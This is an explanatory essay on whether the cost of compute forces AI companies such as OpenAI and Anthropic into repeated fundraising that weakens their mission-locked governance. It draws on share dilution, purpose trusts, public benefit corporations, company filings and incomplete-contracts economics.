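# The capital ratchet argument: whether compute costs erode mission-locked governance at AI companies

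## The argument, and the companies it is about

Some AI companies have adopted a mission lock, a legal arrangement that stops shareholders from using their ordinary votes to redirect a company away from its stated purpose. The capital ratchet argument is the pessimistic claim that such a lock cannot last at a company that builds advanced AI. On this view, compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) costs so much that the company must keep returning to investors, who gain bargaining power each time and use it to loosen the lock.

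OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced the problem first. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former employees and experts in law and AI opposing a later restructuring. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions for computing and staff, more than they thought donors would give, so they set up a subsidiary that could sell stakes to people who wanted a return. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sold shares to investors from its first year. When it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is about 800 times what donors gave OpenAI. Money on this scale comes mostly from people who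 expect a profit, and both companies have promised to put something else ahead of profit in some circumstances.

### Shares, rounds and votes

A funding round is one occasion on which a company sells new shares, or notes that convert into shares, to raise money. The existing holders sell nothing, but their percentage falls because there are now more shares. This fall is dilution. Suppose that the founders of a company own all 100 of its shares, and that it then holds three rounds at rising prices:

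| | New shares | Price per share | Money raised | Founders' stake | Founders' votes, at ten votes per founder share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| Round 1 | 25 | $1m | $25m | 80% | 98% |
| Round 2 | 75 | $2m | $150m | 50% | 91% |
| Round 3 | 50 | $4m | $200m | 40% | 87% |

The founders end with a smaller fraction of a more valuable company, and their 100 shares are worth $400 million at the last price. Whether they still control the company depends on the votes. A share carries economic rights (a claim on profits) and voting rights (a say in decisions), and a company can separate the two. The founders lose their majority in the second round if every share has one vote, but keep it comfortably through all three rounds if each of their own shares has ten.

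Private investors usually buy preferred stock, which pays out before ordinary shares and often carries vetoes or a board seat. The investor in the first round paid $25 million for a fifth of the company. If a buyer acquires the whole company for $40 million, the investor collects the full $25 million first, rather than a fifth of the price ($8 million), and the founders get the remaining $15 million. Above a price of $125 million, the investor does better by converting to ordinary shares and taking a fifth.

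The control terms matter more for the ratchet. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss writes that the lead investor in each major round of an American start-up usually takes a board seat, that investors collect vetoes over strategic decisions, and that by the later stages they may hold most of the board seats. Founders of ordinary start-ups accept this in exchange for growth. The worry is that an AI company's mission lock will erode in the same way, as investors gain more control with each round.

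Dilution alone does not necessarily weaken a mission lock. A company can issue a share that has no claim on profits but elects most of the directors, and that share keeps its power however many others the company sells. Weakening that power requires a rule change. Either the holder agrees to it, or the other parties reach the amendment threshold, the proportion of votes needed to change or remove the lock. Dilution matters to the second route because it changes who holds those votes.

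### Three kinds of mission lock

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a business and has no shareholders of its own. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court if they neglect it. Investors put money into the subsidiary and can own a claim on its profits, while the charity's board keeps control. OpenAI chose this form in 2019 and capped what investors could earn. Few American businesses have such a parent, but many European ones do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites research finding that foundation-owned firms are fairly profitable and do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners.

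A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no individual beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who neglects them. In a purpose trust, the founder, or a court if the founder does not, must name someone else to enforce the terms. The trust works as a lock on a company's mission when it holds a special class of share that elects directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share of this kind, which the trustees cannot sell. Ortutay (2026) explained in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the share gives them votes but no financial gain or loss. The weakness of this arrangement is enforcement. Anthropic's legal advisers have written that the company can sue under the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious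 because stockholders may well sue trustees who harm the company but have little reason to sue trustees who let a profitable and unsafe plan go ahead.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where most technology start-ups incorporate, directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit arm has been one since October 2025. The form remains unusual. Weiss cites a study by Michael Dorff and colleagues that counted 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. The listed examples before Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

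The public benefit corporation form mainly gives directors room to refuse money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this to Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, they would have breached their duties by refusing a price so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed considerations other than price. But little compels them to. Courts defer to directors' judgment about how to balance profit against other interests, and members of the public cannot sue over it. *Not for Private Gain* stresses that this leaves enforcement to shareholders, who have a financial interest in favouring returns. Shareholders also elect the board, unless the company arranges otherwise. The form alone therefore does very little to lock in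 a company's mission, and both OpenAI and Anthropic combine it with one of the stronger arrangements.

### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises and a conclusion. "Concession" here means a change in control rights or mission terms that a company makes to obtain money.

1. An AI company's compute needs outgrow its internal funds, meaning customer receipts and savings.
2. The shortfall gives investors bargaining power over the company.
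3. Investors use that power to win concessions that weaken the mission lock.
4. The company does not get those concessions back.
5. So the lock weakens over successive rounds.

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction, and premise 4 is the catch in this argument. Because of that premise, the argument doesn't require investors to win a concession in every round. If each round carried an independent one-in-ten chance of a concession, the chance of at least one over ten rounds would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if the company can reverse concessions when its finances improve, we can infer little from a long series of rounds about how strong the lock will end up.

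Weiss uses a small model to show that the people who hold the lock can give way even if they sincerely care about the mission, provided that the company's survival seems worth more than the point in dispute. In the model, a start-up's controller wants only what is best for society. Releasing the firm's product would be worth V to society, and a safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product somewhat less profitable. The firm is out of cash, and its investor threatens to let it close, an outcome worth 0, unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. If V is 5, the controller gives in, because 5 is better than 0, and society gets a product worth 5 instead of the 15 it would have had without the threat. If V is −5, the controller refuses and the firm closes, so society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. The threat changes nothing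 only if the product would be harmful even with the feature, as when V is −15.

Weiss's model does not quite establish premise 3, because the investor in it extracts a decision about one product and leaves the company's governance rules unchanged. The ratchet requires investors to ask for a change in those rules, and an investor who can get its way informally may not bother. But the investor does have a reason to ask, because the threat works only while the firm is short of cash, whereas a board seat or an amended charter outlasts the shortage.

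The main counterarguments challenge different premises. One is that fast revenue growth and retained earnings, the profits that a company keeps and reinvests, would undo premise 1, since a company that pays for its own compute has no need to bargain. Anthropic's accounts contain evidence for both sides. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It also puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, reports that observers expect the company to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market. Half a year of positive cash flow does not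 show whether revenue will cover the compute commitments.

Competition among investors threatens premise 2. The argument requires that a company both need money and be in a weak position to bargain for it, but a company that needs money badly may still dictate terms if many funds want to supply it. Palazzolo reports in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that investors are going to unusual lengths to get founders of AI start-ups, particularly former executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, to take their money.

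Reversals count against premise 4. OpenAI is a partial example. It announced in late 2024 that it would end its nonprofit's control of the business, then withdrew that part of the plan in May 2025 after public criticism. Because the change never took effect, this is weaker evidence than if investors had given up a right they already held.

Premise 3 gets less attention than the others but is also open to doubt, because investors may not want the lock removed. Some large technology companies invest to get early access to a model or to sell cloud computing, and a trust that elects directors may not interfere with either goal. Other investors have ethical concerns, and in *The New Corporate Governance* the economists Hart and Zingales note that shareholders sometimes push companies towards actions that may lower their market value.

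### From amoral drift to the ratchet

"Capital ratchet" does not appear to be an established term. It is a label for an argument whose parts appear in several works on start-up finance, corporate purpose and the two AI companies. Venture capital lawyers use "ratchet" differently, for a clause that protects early investors when a later round sells shares at a lower price. The closest named precursor is "amoral drift", Hart and Zingales's (2017) term in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments.

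Their model starts with a company that can choose a clean or a dirty policy. In their example, the clean policy earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage to other people. Each shareholder puts a weight λ between 0 and 1 on that damage, but only when they feel responsible for it. In a vote, a shareholder picks the clean policy if the weighted damage exceeds the extra profit, that is, if 60λ > 50, or λ > 5/6. If most shareholders care that much, a vote would keep the company clean.

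A bidder who cares only about money then offers, say, $120 for the company and announces that it will force out any remaining holders at $110 once it has control. Each shareholder owns a tiny fraction and decides alone. If the bid succeeds, selling brings $120 instead of $110. If it fails, a shareholder who sold loses nothing, because they can buy back in at the clean value of $100. And because one small holding will almost certainly not decide the outcome, the seller hardly feels responsible for the pollution that follows. Everybody sells, including the majority who would have voted against the dirty policy. Boards that foresee such bids adopt the dirty policy first to avoid a takeover.

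No incentive pushes in the opposite direction. A buyer who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for a business that would earn $100 once cleaned up, and would lose $50. This asymmetry plays the same role in the theory of amoral drift as premise 4 does in the ratchet argument.

Hart and Zingales did not think that American companies still faced the danger in its pure form. Delaware's courts have made it very hard for a bidder to offer latecomers a much lower price, and defences known as poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a vote. They thought some drift might persist because boards believe, mistakenly in their view, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. They also reviewed the defences available to a founder who wants the company to stay clean, including shares with unequal votes, a mission written into the charter, a board that picks its own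 successors, and a charitable foundation with a large block of shares. The locks at OpenAI and Anthropic are of these kinds. Hart and Zingales were doubtful about benefit corporations, since courts seldom overrule directors and a mission is harder to measure than a profit.

A private company short of cash is in a different position from a takeover target. A takeover bidder pays the shareholders, and the target can carry on as before if they all refuse. An investor in a funding round pays the company itself, which may be unable to carry on without the money. Amoral drift also relies on thousands of shareholders who each feel too small to be responsible, whereas a private company deals with a few large investors who each know that their terms will make a difference. By Hart and Zingales's reasoning, investors with a conscience should then act on it. The ratchet comes from the company's need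 for money to buy compute, which a defence against hostile bids does not supply.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to private AI companies, while acknowledging that Hart and Zingales had listed companies in mind. It sees the greater danger in pressure from employees and suppliers who hold equity, which locks aimed at shareholders miss. Its main point about funding is that few investors will accept a lower return for a social purpose. A start-up cannot sell shares to the ordinary, fairly public-spirited savers in Hart and Zingales's model, so it has to rely on institutions and wealthy individuals, only some of whom will invest on those terms. To discourage shareholders from pressing for drift, the chapter considers cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the shareholders who pressed for the change, but it would again be hard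 to find anyone to buy this debt.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which restores part of the original setting, while OpenAI has postponed its listing. A hostile bidder of the kind Hart and Zingales described still could not take over Anthropic without the founders' support, because they hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote, as Ortutay reports.

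## Compute bills, revenue and the money that must come from outside

The first premise of the ratchet argument is that an AI company's compute needs outgrow its internal funds. The cash it must raise to fill the gap is its external funding need. In any one year, that need depends on how much of the compute bill falls due before the revenue meant to cover it arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic have each signed compute contracts worth more than ten times their annual revenue. These totals alone don't establish the premise, because about half of Anthropic's falls due after 2030 and revenue at both companies has grown very fast.

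### What the companies owe, and when

Published figures for Anthropic's commitments rose in the weeks before its listing, partly because they covered different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) cited $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases from the October filing. An amendment of 2 November included purchase commitments as well as leases and reached about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the rise was new spending, as the commitment to Google's cloud business grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings. A further amendment on 10 November brought the total to $900.9 billion.

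EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the timetable, and the yearly averages follow from it:

| Period | Falls due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | $30bn |

The bill for the first twelve months is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, and the bill then rises by about two-thirds. The average for the 2030s is low, probably only because Anthropic has yet to sign contracts for most of the compute it will use by then.

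Anthropic cannot easily get out of these contracts. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion or more whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

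OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from leaks and investor presentations. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, an average of $171 billion a year. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the second figure may cover more kinds of spending than the first. OpenAI could still cut part of this planned spending, but its signed commitments come to roughly $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic but owes about two-thirds more over nearly the same period.

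Compute costs were rising steeply well before these contracts. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Costs rising at that rate would outpace the revenue of a company that doubled its sales each year. But companies also need compute to run their models for customers, and that cost grows roughly in line with sales.

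### What customers pay

The table shows each company's revenue and adjusted operating margin for the first three quarters of 2026. The margin is the profit or loss from running the business, as a percentage of revenue, before the cost of paying staff in shares. Anthropic also leaves out the cost of matching its employees' charitable donations.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI margin | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic margin |
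|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7bn | – | $4.7bn | – |
| Second | $6.7bn | −150% | $11.6bn | 19% |
| Third | $10.0bn | −109% | $17.0bn | 15% |

The OpenAI figures come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Anthropic's from Rijo and from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first-quarter numbers are calculated from later growth rates and totals. The revenue columns overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales.

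Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than the company forecast. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) cites projections Anthropic had shared with investors of $70 billion in revenue in 2028. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was already almost that high, and its quarterly revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

Anthropic's margin still fell. It had not reserved enough capacity in advance, so it spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on short-term compute contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about another $600 million, according to Nolan. The large long-term commitments are partly an attempt to stop paying short-term prices.

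OpenAI is spending far more than it earns, but the ratio is improving. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent about $2.35 per dollar, counting stock pay. Revenue grew by nearly half in that quarter, yet the adjusted loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

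### An $80 billion loss with cash coming in

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, even though it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Both figures can be right because only $693 million of the loss came from running the business. Mowshowitz attributes the rest to Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a note that will convert into shares worth $1 billion, and the shares then triple in value. The company now owes the investor shares worth $3 billion, so its accounts show a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. When the note converts, the company issues the shares and the debt disappears. The loss is real for the other shareholders, because the new shares are worth $2 billion more than the investor paid for them, but it does not reduce the company's ability to pay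 for compute. The same effect explains most of the $23.3 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the third quarter.

A smaller gap remains between the operating loss of $693 million and the positive cash flow. Such gaps are common, since paying staff in shares uses no cash and some customers pay before the company can book the sale. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but $2.0 billion of its costs were non-cash charges for the donation-matching programme. Without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

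Forecasts that Anthropic will burn cash concern the years ahead, when its bills will be much larger. Futurum Group noted in June that the company had warned investors that data centre spending could push later quarters into loss. A positive first half does not contradict that warning, and the return to an operating loss in the third quarter partly confirms it.

OpenAI is losing money on every measure. Its third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including stock pay. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The July presentation projected that it would burn $278 billion in total from 2026 to 2030. That was $27 billion less than OpenAI had projected in May, even though planned compute spending had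 risen, because partners are financing much of the construction.

These forecasts give a rough estimate of how much OpenAI still has to raise. If it uses $45 billion of the $278 billion in 2026, it will need another $233 billion over the following four years. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. That would leave a shortfall of around $100 billion by the end of 2030. The estimate mixes forecasts from July and December, so it could be off by tens of billions, but OpenAI would still need to raise money after any plausible correction. On OpenAI's own numbers, the first premise therefore holds for OpenAI for the rest of the decade.

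Anthropic has more money available and less to pay. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November. Of that second sum, $12.5 billion is not additional, because Google and AMD had already promised it in other forms and their share purchases reduced those promises by the same amount. That still leaves Anthropic roughly $250 billion to cover the $70.7 billion due by September 2027. Nearly all the money it raised before the listing was still unspent, held in reserve for future bills.

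### How growth can raise the need for money

A simple model shows why a profitable company might keep returning to investors. Let R be this year's revenue and g the rate at which it will grow next year. The company pays this year for the compute it will use next year, and that compute costs a share s of next year's revenue. Its other costs, such as salaries, take a share m of this year's revenue. The external need is what the company pays out, minus what it receives from customers:

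need = sR(1 + g) + mR − R = R[s(1 + g) + m − 1]

The table shows how much outside money a company with revenue of $10 billion, s = 0.5 and m = 0.3 needs at four rates of growth. It also shows what stake the company must sell to raise that money under two assumptions: that investors value it at $100 billion however fast it grows, or that they value it at ten times next year's revenue. Both valuations include the new money.

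| Growth | Next year's revenue | Outside money needed | Stake sold at a $100bn valuation | Valuation at 10× next year's revenue | Stake sold at that valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10bn | none ($2bn surplus) | none | $100bn | none |
| 40% | $14bn | none | none | $140bn | none |
| 100% | $20bn | $3bn | 3% | $200bn | 1.5% |
| 300% | $40bn | $13bn | 13% | $400bn | 3.3% |

In every row, compute takes 50% of revenue and other costs take 30%, so the company's accounts show a 20% profit whether it stays the same size or quadruples. It runs short of cash when it grows quickly because it must buy compute for a much larger business using receipts from when it was smaller.

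A higher valuation reduces the stake a company must sell to raise a given sum. The company that quadruples needs more than four times as much money as the one that doubles, but if investors value both on expected revenue, it sells only about twice the stake. At ten times next year's revenue, the stake sold in one year cannot exceed 5%, however fast the company grows. If investors pay a higher multiple for faster growth, growing faster can even reduce the stake. At 30 times next year's revenue, the company that quadruples would sell 1.1%.

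If a company quadrupled for five years and sold a 3.3% stake each time, its earlier shareholders would still own about 85% of it. So a company can raise larger sums every year while giving up fairly little ownership. The November sales fit this pattern. Anthropic raised $107 billion, more than its revenue for the whole year, by selling about 7% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's current round, $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, would sell 1.6%. However, an investor with a small stake may still obtain strong terms.

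The model's most questionable assumption is that the company pays for all its compute a year ahead. If it prepaid only half and paid for the rest on delivery, it could grow by 80% a year instead of 40% without outside money. If it prepaid nothing, its 20% profit would cover any rate of growth. Anthropic's cloud contracts are closer to prepaying nothing, because the providers build the data centres and Anthropic pays when it gets the capacity.

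Paying for compute on delivery does not entirely remove the need for outside money, for two reasons. A company has to train a model before it can sell it, so some compute always comes before the revenue it produces. And if the AI company does not pay for the chips in advance, somebody else must. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that. Arrangements like this replace a sale of shares with a debt to suppliers, who have their own contractual rights.

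Ordinary borrowing is another way to raise outside money without selling shares, and both companies plan to use it. Borrowing is easier for a company with steady profits. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

### When retained earnings can replace investors

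Rearranging the model shows what it would take for profits to pay for the compute:

need = R[sg − (1 − s − m)]

The first term is the increase in the compute bill and the second is this year's profit. Retained earnings cover the increase if profit is at least as large, so growth without outside money cannot exceed the profit margin divided by compute's share of revenue. With a 20% margin and a 50% compute share, the limit is 40%.

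Cheaper compute raises this limit quickly. If compute took 35% of revenue instead of 50%, the margin would rise to 35%, and the company could double every year without investors. Anthropic hopes for a similar gain from replacing its short-term contracts with long-term capacity, including its own dedicated infrastructure. Cutting its own prices would lower the limit. If competition forced the company in the example to cut prices by 20%, and it sold no more as a result, it would have no profit left to pay for growth. Anthropic is buying cheaper capacity while its rivals cut prices.

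Anthropic's revenue looks fairly close to covering its existing compute contracts. If its other costs come to 30% of revenue, as in the model, it would need revenue of about $101 billion over the twelve months to September 2027 to pay the $70.7 billion due. Growth of about 17% a quarter would be enough, and its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. The 30% is an assumption, and the calculation excludes any further compute that Anthropic rents at short notice. But Anthropic also has around $250 billion in reserve, so it could pay the year's bills without selling more shares even if the 30% figure is much too low.

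The later years are harder, because Anthropic must pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and its reserves would cover a little over half of that. The remaining $200 billion or so would have to come from customers, at about $12 billion a quarter after all other costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was roughly $2.5 billion, but the two figures are not directly comparable because that profit was calculated after paying for the compute used in the quarter. Revenue does not have to grow nearly as fast as it has recently for Anthropic to meet its existing contracts, though it probably has to keep growing.

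OpenAI is much further from funding itself. With a margin of −109%, it has no earnings to retain and would need outside money even if it stopped growing. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If that happens, a burn of $40 billion would fall from well over 100% of revenue to 38%.

All these calculations take the planned growth as given. A company can reduce its need for outside money by ordering less compute, and one that put its mission first might do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may not earn enough to pay for it. If rivals use investors' money to expand faster, a company that relies on its own profits will probably lose ground.

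The pressure to raise outside money may be stronger in AI than in most industries. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models speed up its own research, and he expects it to need more compute than it has contracted for. On that view, retained earnings will replace investors only when the race slows or one company earns enough to outspend its rivals' investors.

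This qualifies the first premise, which depends on the company matching the spending of competitors who are willing to raise money as well as on the price of compute, because a company with healthy margins can pay for a good deal of growth itself. Anthropic could probably stop raising money for a while and still honour its contracts, but OpenAI could not do so for long without breaking or renegotiating some of its contracts.

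### When growth falls after the order

In the first version of the model, slower growth reduces the need for money, because the company orders less compute for the following year. This stops being true once it has signed a contract it cannot shrink. Suppose that the company with $10 billion of revenue expects to double two years running, to $20 billion and then $40 billion, and has agreed to buy compute on that basis. In the first of those years revenue grows by only 20%, to $12 billion, and the company now expects another 20% in the next. It has to prepay for that next year's compute:

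| | Growth as forecast | Growth falls, order can shrink | Growth falls, order is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20bn | $12bn | $12bn |
| Payment for next year's compute | $20bn | $7.2bn | $20bn |
| Other costs | $6bn | $3.6bn | $3.6bn |
| Outside money needed | $6bn | none ($1.2bn surplus) | $11.6bn |
| Valuation at 10× next year's revenue | $400bn | $144bn | $144bn |
| Stake sold | 1.5% | none | 8.1% |

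With a fixed order, the company needs to raise almost twice as much money while its valuation falls by nearly two-thirds, so it must sell a stake more than five times as large as planned. The example assumes a favorable price, since investors who have just seen the company miss a forecast may well pay less than ten times revenue.

OpenAI may be entering a mild version of this situation. Its annualised revenue, an estimate of yearly sales based on recent subscriptions and usage, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that this was about 20% below the company's internal target. Insiders blamed the disappointing launch of its GPT-6.2 model and customers who had not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly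 and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity.

Two flat months are weak evidence about the next four years, particularly after a quarter in which revenue grew by nearly half. The stall also cannot explain all of OpenAI's recent trouble raising money. OpenAI had already cut the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion by 11 November, when *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) still described the company as having regained momentum.

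A longer stall would be expensive, though. If revenue in 2027 were 20% below the forecast of $105 billion and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn about $61 billion instead of $40 billion. Some costs would fall with sales, because serving fewer requests takes less compute, but fixed contracts would limit the saving. OpenAI's reserves could cover one such year. A second would force it to renegotiate with its suppliers or raise a large sum after missing two forecasts.

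Anthropic has tried to protect itself by ordering less compute than it expects to need. Amodei said that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This makes a shortfall of money less likely but leads to compute shortages when growth is strong, and the $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter may be a result of that caution. Anthropic has since signed hundreds of billions of dollars of new commitments, but it has not published the internal forecasts that would show whether they still fit the low-growth scenario.

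## How the need for money turns into power over a company's rules

Needing outside money does not by itself put a mission lock at risk. OpenAI's current round would sell 1.6% of the company, and a shareholder with 1.6% has no obvious power over the nonprofit that controls it. The ratchet argument therefore depends on its second and third premises, which concern why investors would want control as well as a share of the profits, and why a company would have to give them that control. Economists have studied both questions since around 1990, mostly with ordinary start-ups in mind.

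### Why a share of the profits may not satisfy an investor

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) models a founder with an idea but no money and an investor who cares only about cash. The founder also cares about things that the investor cannot share, such as the satisfaction of running the project. Nobody can list in advance every decision that will come up, so the contract between founder and investor is incomplete and can only settle who will decide.

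*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives an example in which neither a founder nor an investor can be trusted to decide well in every situation. The founder owns 10% of a project and the investor owns the rest. Continuing the project would give the founder satisfaction worth $100 but lose $200 in cash. The investor would close it, which is the better decision for the two of them together. The founder would continue, because closing would save them only $20 and they would give up the satisfaction worth $100. If continuing lost only $80 in cash, it would be the better decision for the two together, but the investor would still close the project.

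An investor who foresees this will pay in a sum I only if the company's pledgeable income, the part of expected profit that it can credibly promise to investors, is at least I. The amount depends on who is in control. Suppose that an AI company will later have to choose between releasing a product quickly and releasing it carefully. Its guardians (the trustees or nonprofit directors who hold the powers of the mission lock) value a careful release at $50 million. The cost of being careful depends on whether rivals turn out to be slow or quick, and the two are equally likely:

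| | Rivals are slow | Rivals are quick |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from a fast release | $100m | $100m |
| Profit from a careful release | $80m | $20m |
| Value of a careful release to the mission | $50m | $50m |
| Better for profit and mission together | Careful ($130m against $100m) | Fast ($100m against $70m) |

The guardians would always choose the careful release, for an average profit of $50 million, while an investor would always choose the fast one, for an average of $100 million. A contract could make control contingent, so that the guardians decide if rivals are slow and the investor decides if they are quick. The company would then make the better choice each time and earn an average profit of $90 million.

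So the company can raise up to $50 million with the guardians in control, up to $90 million with contingent control, and up to $100 million if the investor always decides. Above $100 million, nobody will fund it. The more money the company needs, the more control the guardians give up to the investor. Contingent control resembles ordinary debt, which leaves the owners in charge until the company gets into trouble.

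Leaving the guardians in control and bargaining later does not solve the problem, as Goldstein explains in *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture notes on these models. If rivals are quick, a fast release earns $80 million more than a careful one, so the investor would pay the guardians to allow it. But guardians with all the bargaining power could demand the whole $80 million, leaving the investor with the same $20 million as before. The company then makes the better decision, but its pledgeable income stays at $50 million. If the investor is in control and rivals are slow, the guardians would like to pay $20 million for a careful release, but they have no money and cannot use the good that the release would do as payment.

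In Aghion and Bolton's model, even competition among investors cannot always preserve founder control. Many investors compete, so the founder only has to offer them their money back. But founder control still fails once the sum needed exceeds pledgeable income, because investors who would accept no profit will not accept a loss.

### The ratio on which the two sides disagree

A mission lock reduces pledgeable income by the profit that investors expect the guardians to give up. If E is the expected profit with investors in control and G is the profit given up for the mission, a company can raise I without changing the lock only if

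I / (E − G) ≤ 1.

The company in the example has an E of $100 million and a G of $50 million. Suppose that it raises $40 million in its first round and needs six times as much in its second. The table compares two versions of the second round, one in which expected profits have tripled and one in which they have grown tenfold:

| | First round | Second round, profits tripled | Second round, profits up tenfold |
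|---|---|---|---|
| Money needed (I) | $40m | $240m | $240m |
| Expected profit with investors in control (E) | $100m | $300m | $1,000m |
| Profit given up for the mission (G) | $50m | $150m | $500m |
| Pledgeable income under the lock (E − G) | $50m | $150m | $500m |
| Ratio | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.48 |

If profits have only tripled, the guardians cannot keep full control. Contingent control would be enough, since it would let the company pledge $270 million to investors. If profits have grown tenfold, the lock is safer than it was in the first round, although the company needs just as much money.

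The ratchet argument is that this ratio will rise, because compute bills will grow faster than the profits investors expect. The main counterargument is that it will fall. Both forecasts are consistent with Aghion and Bolton's theory.

Financial economists have described both patterns. *On the governance of start-ups* (Ambec 2004) models a project whose cost becomes clear only after work has begun, and control switches from the founder to the investor once the cost passes a threshold. The founder in this model has no mission but knows more than the investor about how the project is going. Suppose the project will earn either $200 million or $100 million, with equal chances, and would still earn $140 million if the founder pretended the good outcome was the bad one. The investor can collect at most $100 million in the bad outcome, so pretending would leave the founder with $40 million. To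 keep the founder honest, the contract must therefore leave them $40 million in the good outcome. That costs $20 million on average, so only $130 million of the expected $150 million can be pledged to the investor. If the project needs more than that, the investor takes control and pays to find out how it is going.

Ambec's result depends on the cost rising while profits stay the same. Hart uses the opposite pattern to explain why venture capitalists tend to have less control in late rounds, when a firm needs less cash relative to its future profits.

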